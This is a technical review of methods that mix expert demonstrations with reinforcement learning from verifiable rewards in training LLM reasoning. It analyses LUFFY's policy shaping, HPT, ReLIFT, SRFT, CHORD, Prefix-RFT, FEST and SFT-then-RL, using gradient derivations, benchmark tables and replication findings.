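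Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), who introduced this approach in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, start from the view that RLVR mostly amplifies what the base model already does. They want the model to learn from reasoning it would not produce itself, but without the wholesale copying they associate with SFT. They aim to have the model imitate the expert on problems where its own attempts fail, and learn from its own attempts where they succeed.

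### One expert solution in a group of eight

LUFFY keeps GRPO's group of eight solutions per problem. The model writes seven, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the eighth in advance. Yan and colleagues kept only problems for which an automatic checker had confirmed DeepSeek-R1's answer, so the expert solution always gets a reward of 1.

They also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a solution's advantage is simply its reward minus the group's average. If $s$ of the model's seven attempts succeed, the average is $(s+1)/8$, and

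$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{7-s}{8}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = -\frac{s+1}{8}$$

The expert's solution gets the same advantage as any successful attempt by the model.

| Model's successes out of 7 | Advantage of each success, including the expert's | Advantage of each failure | Expert's share of the total positive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.875 | −0.125 | 100% |
| 1 | +0.75 | −0.25 | 50% |
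| 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 25% |
| 6 | +0.125 | −0.875 | 14% |
| 7 | 0 | none | none |

When all seven attempts fail, the expert's solution gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, so the update pushes the model towards the expert's text. Plain GRPO would produce no update from this problem. When six of the seven succeed, the expert's advantage is only +0.125, and the one failure, at −0.875, has as much weight as the six successful attempts and the expert's solution combined. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

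Imitation therefore fades separately for each problem as the model improves on it. The earlier work on robot hands reduced the weight of the demonstrations on a fixed schedule. In LUFFY, the expert's solution keeps its full weight on any problem the model still fails after hundreds of training steps.

The shares in the table are fractions of whole solutions, but the loss is summed over tokens. DeepSeek-R1's solutions can run to 8,192 tokens and are longer than those the model writes at the start of training, so the expert has more influence early on than its share of one solution in eight suggests.

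### Why unlikely tokens get so little weight

To correct for text that another model wrote, GRPO needs that model's token probabilities. DeepSeek-R1's weights are public, but its tokenizer differs from that of the model being trained, and anyone using a ready-made dataset would have to compute the probabilities. Yan and colleagues set the expert's probability to 1 for every token instead.

GRPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is then just $p$, the current model's own probability for the expert's token. Strictly speaking, this ratio no longer corrects for the difference between the two models. The correction works only if the expert could also have produced the texts that the model writes, and an expert that assigns probability 1 to each of its tokens could have produced only one text.

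The choice also determines which tokens the model learns from. A language model computes a score $z$, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising a token's logit raises its probability at the rate $\partial p/\partial z = p(1-p)$. The objective for an expert token with advantage $A$ is $A\,p$, while SFT maximises $\log p$, so the updates to the logit are

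$$\frac{\partial (A\,p)}{\partial z} = A\,p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial z} = 1-p$$

Suppose the model gives a token in the expert's solution a probability of 1%. SFT pushes on that token with a strength of 0.99, and the mixed objective with a strength of about 0.010 (times the advantage). For a token at 50%, the strengths are 0.5 and 0.25. SFT therefore pushes hardest on the expert tokens to which the model gives the lowest probability. The mixed objective pushes 25 times harder on the 50% token than on the 1% token, even though the 1% token may be the step the model needs to learn.

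Yan and colleagues attribute a collapse in entropy to this weighting. Training quickly raises the probability of expert tokens that were already likely, but the model hardly learns the others, so its rollouts become less varied. In their experiment, entropy fell much faster than in plain RLVR. Validation scores rose quickly at first, then levelled off, and plain RLVR eventually caught up.

The same weighting can work well when a model is trained only by imitation, as Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% on five mathematics benchmarks after training with the $p$ objective, against 22.7% after ordinary SFT on the same data. Ordinary SFT did better on text-art puzzles, which were rare in the model's pretraining data. Favouring likely tokens apparently helps imitation when the model is already good at the subject. It may be more harmful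 in mixed-policy training because reinforcement learning also depends on variety in the model's own attempts.

### Shaping the update

LUFFY's remedy, which Yan and colleagues call policy shaping, replaces $p$ in the objective for expert tokens with

$$f(p) = \frac{p}{p+\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

This function rises steeply while $p$ is small and flattens out as $p$ approaches 1, so an increase in probability counts for more if the token was unlikely. Its slope is $f'(p) = \gamma/(p+\gamma)^2$, and by the chain rule the update to the logit becomes

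$$\frac{\partial\, (A f(p))}{\partial z} = A\,\frac{\gamma\,p(1-p)}{(p+\gamma)^2}$$

The table compares the three weightings, taking the advantage as 1.

| Model's probability for the expert's token | Plain SFT | Mixed, unshaped | Mixed, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.069 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

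Shaping strengthens the push on tokens with probabilities below about 22% and weakens it on those above. A token at 1% now gets a slightly stronger push than one at 50%, and tokens that are already likely get very little, which slows the rise in the model's certainty. The push is strongest at a probability of about 8% and fades at much lower probabilities, so LUFFY is much better at teaching steps that are unlikely under the model than steps that are almost impossible.

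The ratio of the shaped weight to the SFT weight is $\gamma p/(p+\gamma)^2$, which is at most 1/4 for any $\gamma$. *MOER* (Zhong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this objective and several related ones as softened forms of SFT, and this bound supports that description.

The best value of $\gamma$ had to be found by experiment. Yan and colleagues tried five values from 0.05 to 0.5, and 0.1 gave the highest average. That average, 50.1, is also their headline test result, so the tuning may have inflated it slightly. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also chose 0.1 after trying 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2. For coding, Zhong and colleagues raised $\gamma$ to 0.2 to keep LUFFY's training stable.

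### What the convergence theorem proves

Yan and colleagues also prove that mixed-policy training converges. Let $J$ be the objective, $\theta^0$ the starting parameters, $\theta^\star$ the best ones and $K$ the number of updates. With a suitable step size,

$$\min_{0\le k<K}\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\nabla J(\theta^k)\rVert^2\right] \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,\bigl(J(\theta^\star)-J(\theta^0)\bigr)\,L\,\overline{w}}{K\,\underline{w}}}$$

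Here $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change, $\sigma$ limits its size, and $\underline{w}$ and $\overline{w}$ are the smallest and largest values allowed for the ratio between the model's and the expert's probabilities. The right-hand side shrinks as $1/\sqrt{K}$, so quadrupling the number of updates halves the bound. At some point in a long enough run, the expected gradient is therefore close to zero, meaning that training is near a stationary point.

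A stationary point may be a poor local optimum, or a point from which the objective could still rise in some direction. The theorem doesn't show that the model learns the expert's reasoning or ends up better than it would with plain RLVR. A run whose entropy collapses early could still satisfy the theorem.

The theorem also doesn't cover LUFFY as it was trained. The proof is for the unshaped objective and assumes that clipping keeps the ratio within fixed limits. Yan and colleagues don't clip the ratio for the expert's tokens, so it has no fixed minimum. If the ratio could fall to one millionth, the theorem's bound would be a thousand times looser than with equal weights.

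The LUFFY paper also argues informally that shaping makes the weights less variable and training therefore more stable. This argument assumes that the ratio averages 1 and sometimes exceeds 1. The ratio cannot exceed 1 once the expert's probability is set to 1, so the case for LUFFY rests on its experiments.

### Gains over plain reinforcement learning

Yan and colleagues drew their training data from OpenR1-Math-220k, an open collection of mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They took a subset of 94,000 problems and removed those whose solutions were wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens, which left about 45,000. The main runs lasted 500 steps with 128 problems per step, or about one and a half passes through the data. The reward depended only on the final answer.

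The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. Yan and colleagues tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC (an easier American contest), MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. To see whether the training carried over to other subjects, they also used three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge: ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
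|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| Best earlier RLVR model | 43.7 | 51.6 |
| Plain RLVR by Yan and colleagues | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| LUFFY, 860 steps | 50.4 | 61.8 |

The paper's headline gains of 6.4 points in mathematics and 6.2 points on the other tests compare LUFFY with the best earlier models, Oat-Zero and OpenReasoner-Zero respectively, which other teams had trained on different data. The plain RLVR run in the third row isolates the effect of the expert's solutions much better, because it used the same problems and the same number of solutions per problem as LUFFY. LUFFY beat that run by 4.6 points in mathematics and only 0.5 on the other tests. The longer run did better outside mathematics, but Yan and colleagues report no equally long run of plain RLVR.

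The gain in mathematics was also uneven. LUFFY beat plain RLVR by 10.4 points on OlympiadBench and 7.8 on AIME 2025, but was 1.8 points behind on Minerva. On AIME 2024, LUFFY scored 29.4%, below Oat-Zero's 33.4%.

Yan and colleagues reported that LUFFY also beat SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) overturned that comparison in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* by showing that software bugs had weakened the SFT models.

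The bugs did not affect the plain RLVR run, but LUFFY's score was lower when others repeated the experiment. Zhong and colleagues obtained 48.4 on the six mathematics benchmarks, and Limozin and colleagues obtained 46.3 in a single run. These scores would reduce the gain over the original plain RLVR score of 45.5 from 4.6 points to 2.9 or 0.8. Yan and colleagues describe their improvement as statistically significant, but their test resampled the benchmark results, so it could not measure how much the score would vary between training runs.

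LUFFY changed how the model reasons. Yan and colleagues measured how closely each model's solutions matched DeepSeek-R1's on 1,000 problems held out from training, using BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 100. The model trained with plain RLVR scored 8.8, LUFFY 44.8 and the SFT model 57.5. LUFFY's solutions also grew longer early in training, while its reward dipped before overtaking plain RLVR's. By about step 200, entropy under plain RLVR had fallen almost to zero, while LUFFY's stayed higher throughout.

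### Which changes produced the gain

In their ablations, Yan and colleagues added LUFFY's components one at a time and found that placing an expert solution in the group was not enough. The table gives average scores on the six mathematics benchmarks.

| Change to the objective | With an expert solution | Model's own attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 45.5 |
| Shaping | 47.8 | 42.0 |
| No clipping of the model's own attempts | not reported | 44.9 |
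| Shaping and no clipping | 50.1 | not reported |

Without shaping, adding the expert's solutions left the model 1.1 points below plain RLVR. Shaping raised the score by 3.4 points when an expert solution was present but lowered it by 3.5 points when it was not, so it cannot be a general improvement to GRPO. This fits the explanation that the expert's unlikely tokens are worth learning and that the model mostly fails to learn them without shaping.

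The remaining 2.3 points came from removing clipping on the model's own attempts. Clipping normally stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the attempt. Expert solutions change the model quickly, so tokens in its own attempts reached this limit more often than in plain RLVR. Yan and colleagues removed the limit to let the model change more freely.

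That freedom can make training unstable. LUFFY normally makes two updates from each batch of rollouts. When Zhong and colleagues made four updates on smaller batches instead, entropy rose sharply and performance collapsed midway through training. LUFFY also collapsed when they ran it on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, a larger model than any in the original paper. Part of the reported gain therefore depends on a setting that may not work in other training runs.

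### Training a weaker model

LUFFY also improved on plain RLVR for three other models. The average on the six mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.0 to 38.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 35.2 to 40.7 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, and from 9.6 to 13.2 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker at mathematics, so it provides the most direct test of whether expert solutions can make training work where it would otherwise fail. Yan and colleagues assumed that harder problems need longer solutions, so they made two training sets based on the length of DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions. The Easy set had 7,300 problems with solutions of up to 2,000 tokens, and the Hard set had 25,400 with solutions of up to 4,000. Plain RLVR worked on the Easy set, but its training reward collapsed to zero on the Hard set. LUFFY's reward rose steadily on both.

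This is good evidence that expert solutions can keep training going where plain RLVR breaks down, but weaker evidence that plain RLVR failed because the model had no successes to learn from. The Hard set, as defined, seems to include the Easy problems, and the model could earn rewards on those when it trained on them alone. Successes may have been too rare in the larger set, or training may have become unstable for another reason.

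The scores in the benchmark comparison were low even though they come from training on the Easy set. LUFFY's 13.2 was below the 17.1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the model. When Limozin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with LUFFY on the full dataset, its training reward stayed below 30% for all 500 steps. They argue that one expert solution has too little influence among seven attempts that earn almost no reward. The shaped objective may add to the problem, because when the model assigns a token a probability of 0.1%, LUFFY pushes the model toward that token only about a hundredth as strongly as SFT does, and a weak model is likely to meet more such tokens in an expert's solution.

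## Other ways to combine imitation and reward in one training run

LUFFY adds a complete expert solution to every group of rollouts and weights it by its advantage. Other mixed-policy methods control the expert's influence differently. Some imitate only on problems the model fails, while others always imitate but adjust the weight of imitation. The expert can also write only the opening of a solution, or influence the choice of tokens during generation.

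### One formula for both kinds of update

Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the updates of SFT and reinforcement learning as one formula with four parts:

$$\text{grad} = \mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}\cdot\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\cdot\hat{A}\cdot\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$$

The likelihood gradient $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ is the change in the parameters that raises a token's probability fastest, and is the same in every method. The advantage $\hat{A}$ sets the direction and size of the update. The reference denominator $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rescales the update for each token, so a smaller denominator gives a larger update. The stabilisation mask $\mathbb{1}_{\text{stable}}$ is 0 for tokens whose probability has already moved too far and 1 for all others.

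| Part | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Demonstration | Model's own rollouts |
| Stabilisation mask | Always 1 | 0 where clipping applies |
| Reference denominator | Current model's probability | Model's probability when it wrote the rollout |
| Advantage | Always 1 | Reward relative to the group |

With SFT's entries, the formula becomes $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the usual SFT gradient. LUFFY sets the denominator to 1 for expert text, which removes the extra weight SFT gives to unlikely tokens.

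Lv and colleagues derive the formula from a single objective:

$$J_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)] - \mu\,\text{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for differing from $\pi_\beta$, the source of the demonstrations. The gradient of this objective is the reinforcement learning gradient plus $\mu$ times the SFT gradient, and the paper concludes that reinforcement learning and SFT don't inherently conflict.

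The formula is useful for comparing methods, but it doesn't show which one will work. Any two losses can be added together, even if their gradients point in opposite directions. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.1 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with reinforcement learning plus a plain SFT loss, and 45.5 with reinforcement learning alone.

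### Switching to imitation when the model fails

Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), which Lv and colleagues propose in the same paper, uses either SFT or reinforcement learning on each problem. The model writes eight rollouts, and $P$ is the share that succeed. The loss is then

$$L = \begin{cases} L_{\text{SFT}} & \text{if } P \le \gamma \\ L_{\text{RL}} & \text{if } P > \gamma \end{cases}$$

For the Qwen models the threshold $\gamma$ is 0, so the model imitates the demonstration only when all eight rollouts fail. The reasoning is that the model benefits from exploring problems it can already solve but needs guidance first on those it can't. Imitation therefore dominates early in training and shrinks to a small share as the model improves. This shift took longer for the 1.5-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one.

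In a test of three thresholds on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, imitating only after complete failure ($\gamma = 0$) worked best. It averaged 41.9 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 38.7 for $\gamma = 1/8$ and 39.0 for $\gamma = 2/8$. Keeping the switch but replacing SFT with LUFFY's objective for expert text lowered the average to 38.1. SFT pushes up unlikely tokens more strongly than LUFFY's objective does, which seems to help when all of the model's own attempts fail.

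HPT averaged 52.7 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 49.8 for LUFFY, 46.5 for SFT followed by GRPO, and 43.1 for GRPO alone. Its lead over SFT followed by GRPO may be overstated, because Limozin and colleagues found software bugs that had weakened SFT baselines in this line of work.

ReLIFT, introduced by Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, also imitates after complete failure, but it collects the failed problems and trains on them in batches:

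1. Run GRPO with eight rollouts per problem.
2. When all eight fail, put the problem and a verified demonstration in a store.
3. When the store holds enough problems for a batch (64 in the recommended setting), take one SFT step on them, then return to GRPO.

The SFT loss includes a small bonus for token entropy, which keeps the model from becoming too certain of the expert's wording:

$$L_{\text{FT}} = L_{\text{SFT}} - \alpha\,\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t H_t,\qquad \alpha = 0.0001$$

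Ma and colleagues chose this design after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately with SFT and with reinforcement learning. On 1,000 held-out problems, reinforcement learning gave better results on those the starting model had often solved. SFT gave better results on those the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, but SFT also made the model fail some problems it had previously solved.

Their ablation separates the choice of problems from the timing of the SFT steps. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro.

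| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| ReLIFT | 52.6 |
| SFT step every 8 reinforcement learning steps | 49.1 |
| Same store, filled with problems the model could sometimes solve | 45.5 |
| SFT step after every reinforcement learning step | 23.8 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 46.9 |

Imitating solutions to problems the model could sometimes solve was slightly worse than not imitating at all. This result is stronger evidence for choosing failed problems for imitation than HPT's threshold test, where a higher threshold also increased the total amount of imitation. ReLIFT needed about 8,600 demonstrations, compared with the 46,000 available to LUFFY.

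### Adjusting the weight of imitation

SRFT (Supervised Reinforcement Fine-Tuning) uses demonstrations on every problem and adjusts their weight according to the model's entropy $H$. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, add four terms:

$$L = \underbrace{0.5\,e^{-H}L_{\text{SFT}}}_{\text{imitation}} + \underbrace{L_{\text{RL}}^{\text{demo}}}_{\text{expert as a rollout}} + \underbrace{0.1\,e^{H}\,\mathbb{E}[-\log\pi_\theta(y^+)]}_{\text{own successes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_\theta(y^-)]}_{\text{own failures}}$$

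The second term treats the demonstration as another member of the group, much as LUFFY does without shaping. The entropy weights are held constant during each update, so the model cannot lower its loss by changing its entropy. High entropy reduces the weight of imitation because Fu and colleagues expect unfamiliar expert text to disrupt an uncertain model. The model's own successes get less weight when entropy is low, since reinforcing them makes the model even more certain.

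Replacing the imitation weight with a constant 1 lowered the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 59.1 to 55.1, and replacing the weight on the model's successes with 1 lowered it to 56.2. But each change also made the weight much larger. As entropy rises from 0 to 0.5, the imitation weight only falls from 0.5 to 0.30, and the weight on successes rises from 0.1 to 0.16. So the ablation may show only that smaller weights work better. A fair test of the entropy rule would use constants within those ranges.

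SRFT's results have also been hard to reproduce. Lv and colleagues wrote their own version because the official code was not public. Their version averages 49.9 on the same five benchmarks, compared with 55.3 for LUFFY.

CHORD sets the weight of imitation without measuring entropy. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, combine the two losses with a global weight $\mu$:

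$$L = (1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + \mu\,L_{\text{SFT}}$$

One version lowers $\mu$ from 0.9 to 0.05 over the first 200 steps. Zhang and colleagues wanted a gradual transition because SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions first lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then raised it above its starting level, and eventually led to overfitting. The model already had its own style, and its mathematics answers averaged 659 tokens, compared with 6,132 for the expert's.

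The other version keeps $\mu$ at 0.1 and gives each expert token its own weight, based on the probability $p_t$ that the model assigns to it:

$$L_{\text{SFT-}\phi} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)\,\log p_t\right]$$

The weight $p_t(1-p_t)$ is largest when a token's probability is 50% and approaches zero as the probability nears 0 or 1. Training on very unlikely tokens could disrupt what the model already does well, and training on very likely ones would only make it more certain. If the weight is held constant during differentiation, the gradient on the token's logit has magnitude $p_t(1-p_t)^2$. For a token with 1% probability, this is 0.0098, compared with 0.082 under LUFFY's shaping and 0.99 under SFT.

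LUFFY amplifies unlikely expert tokens as steps the model needs to learn, whereas CHORD suppresses them as a source of disruption. The starting models may partly explain this difference, because LUFFY's main experiments used a base model that had not been instruction-tuned.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MMLU-Pro | Tokens per mathematics answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
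| GRPO | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 1,423 |
| CHORD, decaying $\mu$ | 60.8 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 43.3 | 6,081 |
| CHORD, token weights | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 2,444 |

The two versions scored about the same on mathematics. With a decaying $\mu$, however, the model adopted the expert's long answers and fell slightly behind GRPO on MMLU-Pro. The token weights avoided both effects. With a constant $\mu$ of 0.1, ordinary SFT loss hurt training, while the weighted loss led to higher rewards than GRPO alone.

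### Three updates for the same problem

If two of eight rollouts succeed on a problem, GRPO's advantage is 1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. For this case, the table shows how HPT, SRFT and CHORD would weight the rollouts and how strongly they would push two demonstration tokens, one to which the model gives a probability of 1% and one to which it gives 50%. It assumes $\gamma = 0$ for HPT, an entropy of 0.3 for SRFT, and token weights with $\mu = 0.1$ for CHORD. The methods average over tokens and rollouts differently, so the numbers show the balance within each method, not the size of the whole update.

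| Method | Each success | Each failure | Expert token at 1% | Expert token at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPT | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| SRFT | +0.135 | −1 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| CHORD | +1.56 | −0.52 | 0.001 | 0.0125 |

HPT ignores the demonstration because the model has succeeded at least once. Its update is exactly GRPO's.

SRFT combines SFT on the demonstration with RL on both the demonstration and the model's own attempts. For the attempts, it uses the raw reward of 1 or −1 instead of the group advantage, so the six failures outweigh the two successes by about 22 to 1. It adds the demonstration to the eight rollouts as a ninth group member, with an advantage of 1.41. For the demonstration token with 1% probability, nearly all of the push comes from the SFT term, because the RL term multiplies the advantage by the token's probability.

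CHORD keeps 90% of the GRPO update and adds a small amount of imitation. In its mathematics experiments, the 5,000 problems with demonstrations did not overlap with the 20,000 used for reinforcement learning. The expert tokens in the table would therefore come from a different problem, and the two successes would not affect them.

Only HPT makes imitation depend mainly on whether the model can solve the problem. If all eight rollouts had failed, HPT would switch entirely to SFT, with pushes of 0.99 and 0.5 on the two expert tokens. SRFT would still push the model away from its eight failures and would double the demonstration's advantage to 2.83. CHORD would get no training signal from the rollouts and would continue imitating at the same rate.

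### Joining an expert opening to the model's own ending

Prefix-RFT, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, replaces one of eight ordinary rollouts with a solution that the expert begins and the model finishes:

1. Sample seven ordinary rollouts.
2. Cut a demonstration after a randomly chosen share of its length, and let the model write the rest.
3. Compute advantages for all eight solutions together.
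4. Update on every token the model wrote, but on only the 20% of the expert's tokens where the model's entropy is highest.

At the start of training, the opening covers 95% of the demonstration. The opening's minimum length then falls gradually to 5%, while the maximum stays at 95%. The model therefore practises endings first and later has to write more of the solution itself.

The expert's opening shares the advantage of the joined solution. If that solution succeeds and the seven ordinary rollouts fail, its advantage is +0.875 (without division by the standard deviation), the same as for an expert solution in LUFFY. But the model writes the ending, so the joined solution can fail. If it fails while two ordinary rollouts succeed, its advantage is −0.25, and the update pushes the model away from a sound expert opening. This should be uncommon for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which finished almost all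 of its joined solutions correctly after about 100 steps.

Huang and colleagues limit training on the expert's tokens because those tokens can dominate the update. In the first 25 steps, the average gradient size was 0.44 when they updated on all of them and 0.23 when they left the opening out of the update. They prefer high-entropy tokens, where the model spreads its probability over several options, because training on the expert's token where the model puts most of its probability on a different one would cause an abrupt change.

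| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 45.5 |
| Expert opening, not trained on | 45.4 |
| Expert opening, all tokens trained on | 45.7 |
| Expert opening, constant weight of 0.001 | 43.8 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 |

In this experiment, showing the model an expert opening did not help unless the model also learned from some of the opening's tokens. Learning from all of them hardly helped either. When Huang and colleagues applied the 20% rule to ordinary rollouts without demonstrations, the score was 43.8, so the rule alone does not explain the gain. Still, this result comes from training with one guided rollout in eight on a broad set of problems, and other researchers, using different problems and schedules, report success with openings they never train on.

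### Mixing the expert in while the model writes

An expert model can also influence each token as the model generates a rollout. In logit fusion, the sampler takes a weighted average of the two models' logits. With a weight of $\lambda$ on the expert, the combined distribution is

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(v) \propto \pi_\theta(v)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_E(v)^{\lambda}$$

Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 1% while the expert gives it 90%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the fused probability is about 23%, whereas averaging the two probabilities directly would give 45.5%. Fusion favours tokens that have a reasonable probability under both models, so the rollouts stay closer to what the model might generate on its own. With $\lambda = 0$, they are ordinary on-policy rollouts.

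Logit fusion avoids one of LUFFY's problems. The exact probability of sampling each token is known, so GRPO can correct for the mixture without assuming that the expert's probability was 1. However, the two models need matching vocabularies, and the expert has to run throughout sampling, so a file of human solutions is not enough.

MENTOR (Mixed-policy Expert Navigation for Token-level Optimization of Reasoning), introduced in 2025, uses expert guidance only at critical decision points. The argument for this is that copying whole solutions helps the model find correct answers but makes its attempts less varied. Guidance at a few well-chosen points could supply the step the model is missing and let it work out the rest itself. The earlier experiment with Qwen3-4B makes this plausible, since changing about 4% of the base model's tokens reproduced nearly all of RLVR's gain in single-attempt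 accuracy.

### Training with 128 demonstrations

Most of these methods draw on thousands of demonstrations. FEST (few-shot demonstration-guided RLVR) uses 128, chosen at random. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on about 46,000 problems with known answers and added a second loss for the 128 with demonstrations:

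$$L_E = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta r^+ - \beta r^-\bigr)\right],\qquad r^{\pm} = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{\pm}\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^{\pm}\mid x)}$$

Here $y^+$ is the demonstration, $y^-$ is the model's own attempt at the same problem, $\pi_0$ is the model before training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is a form of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model to prefer one response over another. An update step moves the parameters in the direction

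$$\beta\,\sigma\bigl(\beta(r^- - r^+)\bigr)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\bigr]$$

This combines the three components that the paper presents as essential. The first gradient trains the model to imitate the demonstration, and the second pushes it away from its own attempt. The factor $\sigma$ in front shrinks as the model comes to favour the demonstration, from 0.5 when $\beta(r^+ - r^-)$ is 0 to 0.05 when it is 3. This decay is meant to limit overfitting, since every step uses the same 128 solutions. The strength $\beta$ also depends on whether the model solved the problem, because a correct attempt that differs from the demonstration needs less correction.

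A variant called FEST-GRPO replaces the push away from the model's attempts with a token-by-token GRPO loss. Its ablation gives these averages on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Training on the 128 problems with demonstrations | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Model's own attempts, ordinary GRPO | 40.6 |
| Model's own attempts, decaying weight | 28.8 |
| Imitation, decaying weight | 39.9 |
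| Imitation and own attempts, decaying weight | 42.4 |

Imitation alone added almost nothing, so the gain depends on contrasting the demonstration with the model's own attempt. The decaying-weight version collapsed without imitation because, late in training, its only training signal on those problems was what to avoid. The evidence for the decay itself is weaker, because the comparison without it, which scored 37.3, used the full set of demonstrations instead of the 128.

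FEST-GRPO scored 41.3 and 41.2 with two other random sets of 128 demonstrations, so its lead over plain reinforcement learning ranged from 1.4 to 2.6 points. With the same 128 demonstrations, ReLIFT scored 40.5, HPT 38.8, LUFFY 37.9 and CHORD with token weights 37.6. Of these four, only ReLIFT beat plain reinforcement learning.

Plain reinforcement learning did so well partly because Yan, Schwing and Wang raised its learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$. At the higher rate, it performed as well as ReLIFT did with access to all the demonstrations. Ma and colleagues had trained their reinforcement learning baseline at $10^{-6}$, so some of ReLIFT's reported advantage may come from the baseline learning too slowly.

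## The case for imitation first and reinforcement learning second

In the two-stage recipe, SFT-then-RL, a model imitates expert demonstrations until it can solve a good share of the training problems, then trains with RLVR without any expert text. Many developers of open reasoning models use this recipe. The papers that introduced LUFFY and similar methods, which blend demonstrations into reinforcement learning, reported better results than the two-stage recipe gave. But Limozin and colleagues showed in April 2026 that software bugs had weakened the SFT models in some of those comparisons. With the bugs fixed, the two-stage recipe performed better in mathematics.

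The argument for imitation first is that RLVR rarely gets a useful signal on hard problems. If SFT raises the success rate on a problem from 0.1% to 30%, the share of eight-rollout groups with at least one success rises from 0.8% to 94%, and GRPO learns something almost every time the problem comes up. In a mixed-policy run, the model has to learn the expert's methods and refine them at the same time, and early on it has few successes to refine.

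Training rewards fit this account. On Llama-3.1-8B, Limozin and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage began at a reward of about 60%, while LUFFY and ReLIFT stayed below 30% for all 500 steps. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it began above 80%, which neither LUFFY nor ReLIFT reached.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 began with imitation

DeepSeek added its initial SFT stage for a different reason, which was to make the model's reasoning more readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on the same 671-billion-parameter base model. One of them, R1-Zero, went straight to reinforcement learning. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

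For R1, DeepSeek therefore began with SFT on a few thousand demonstrations, a step known as a cold start. Most of the mathematical demonstrations came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled its solutions, kept readable ones with correct answers, and used human annotators and another model to rewrite them in a more natural style. DeepSeek says its motive was mainly to make a better product.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
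|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
| R1 after the initial SFT | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 |
| R1 after a second SFT stage | 78.1 | 77.3 | 64.6 |
| R1 after a second reinforcement learning stage | 79.8 | 78.8 | 65.9 |

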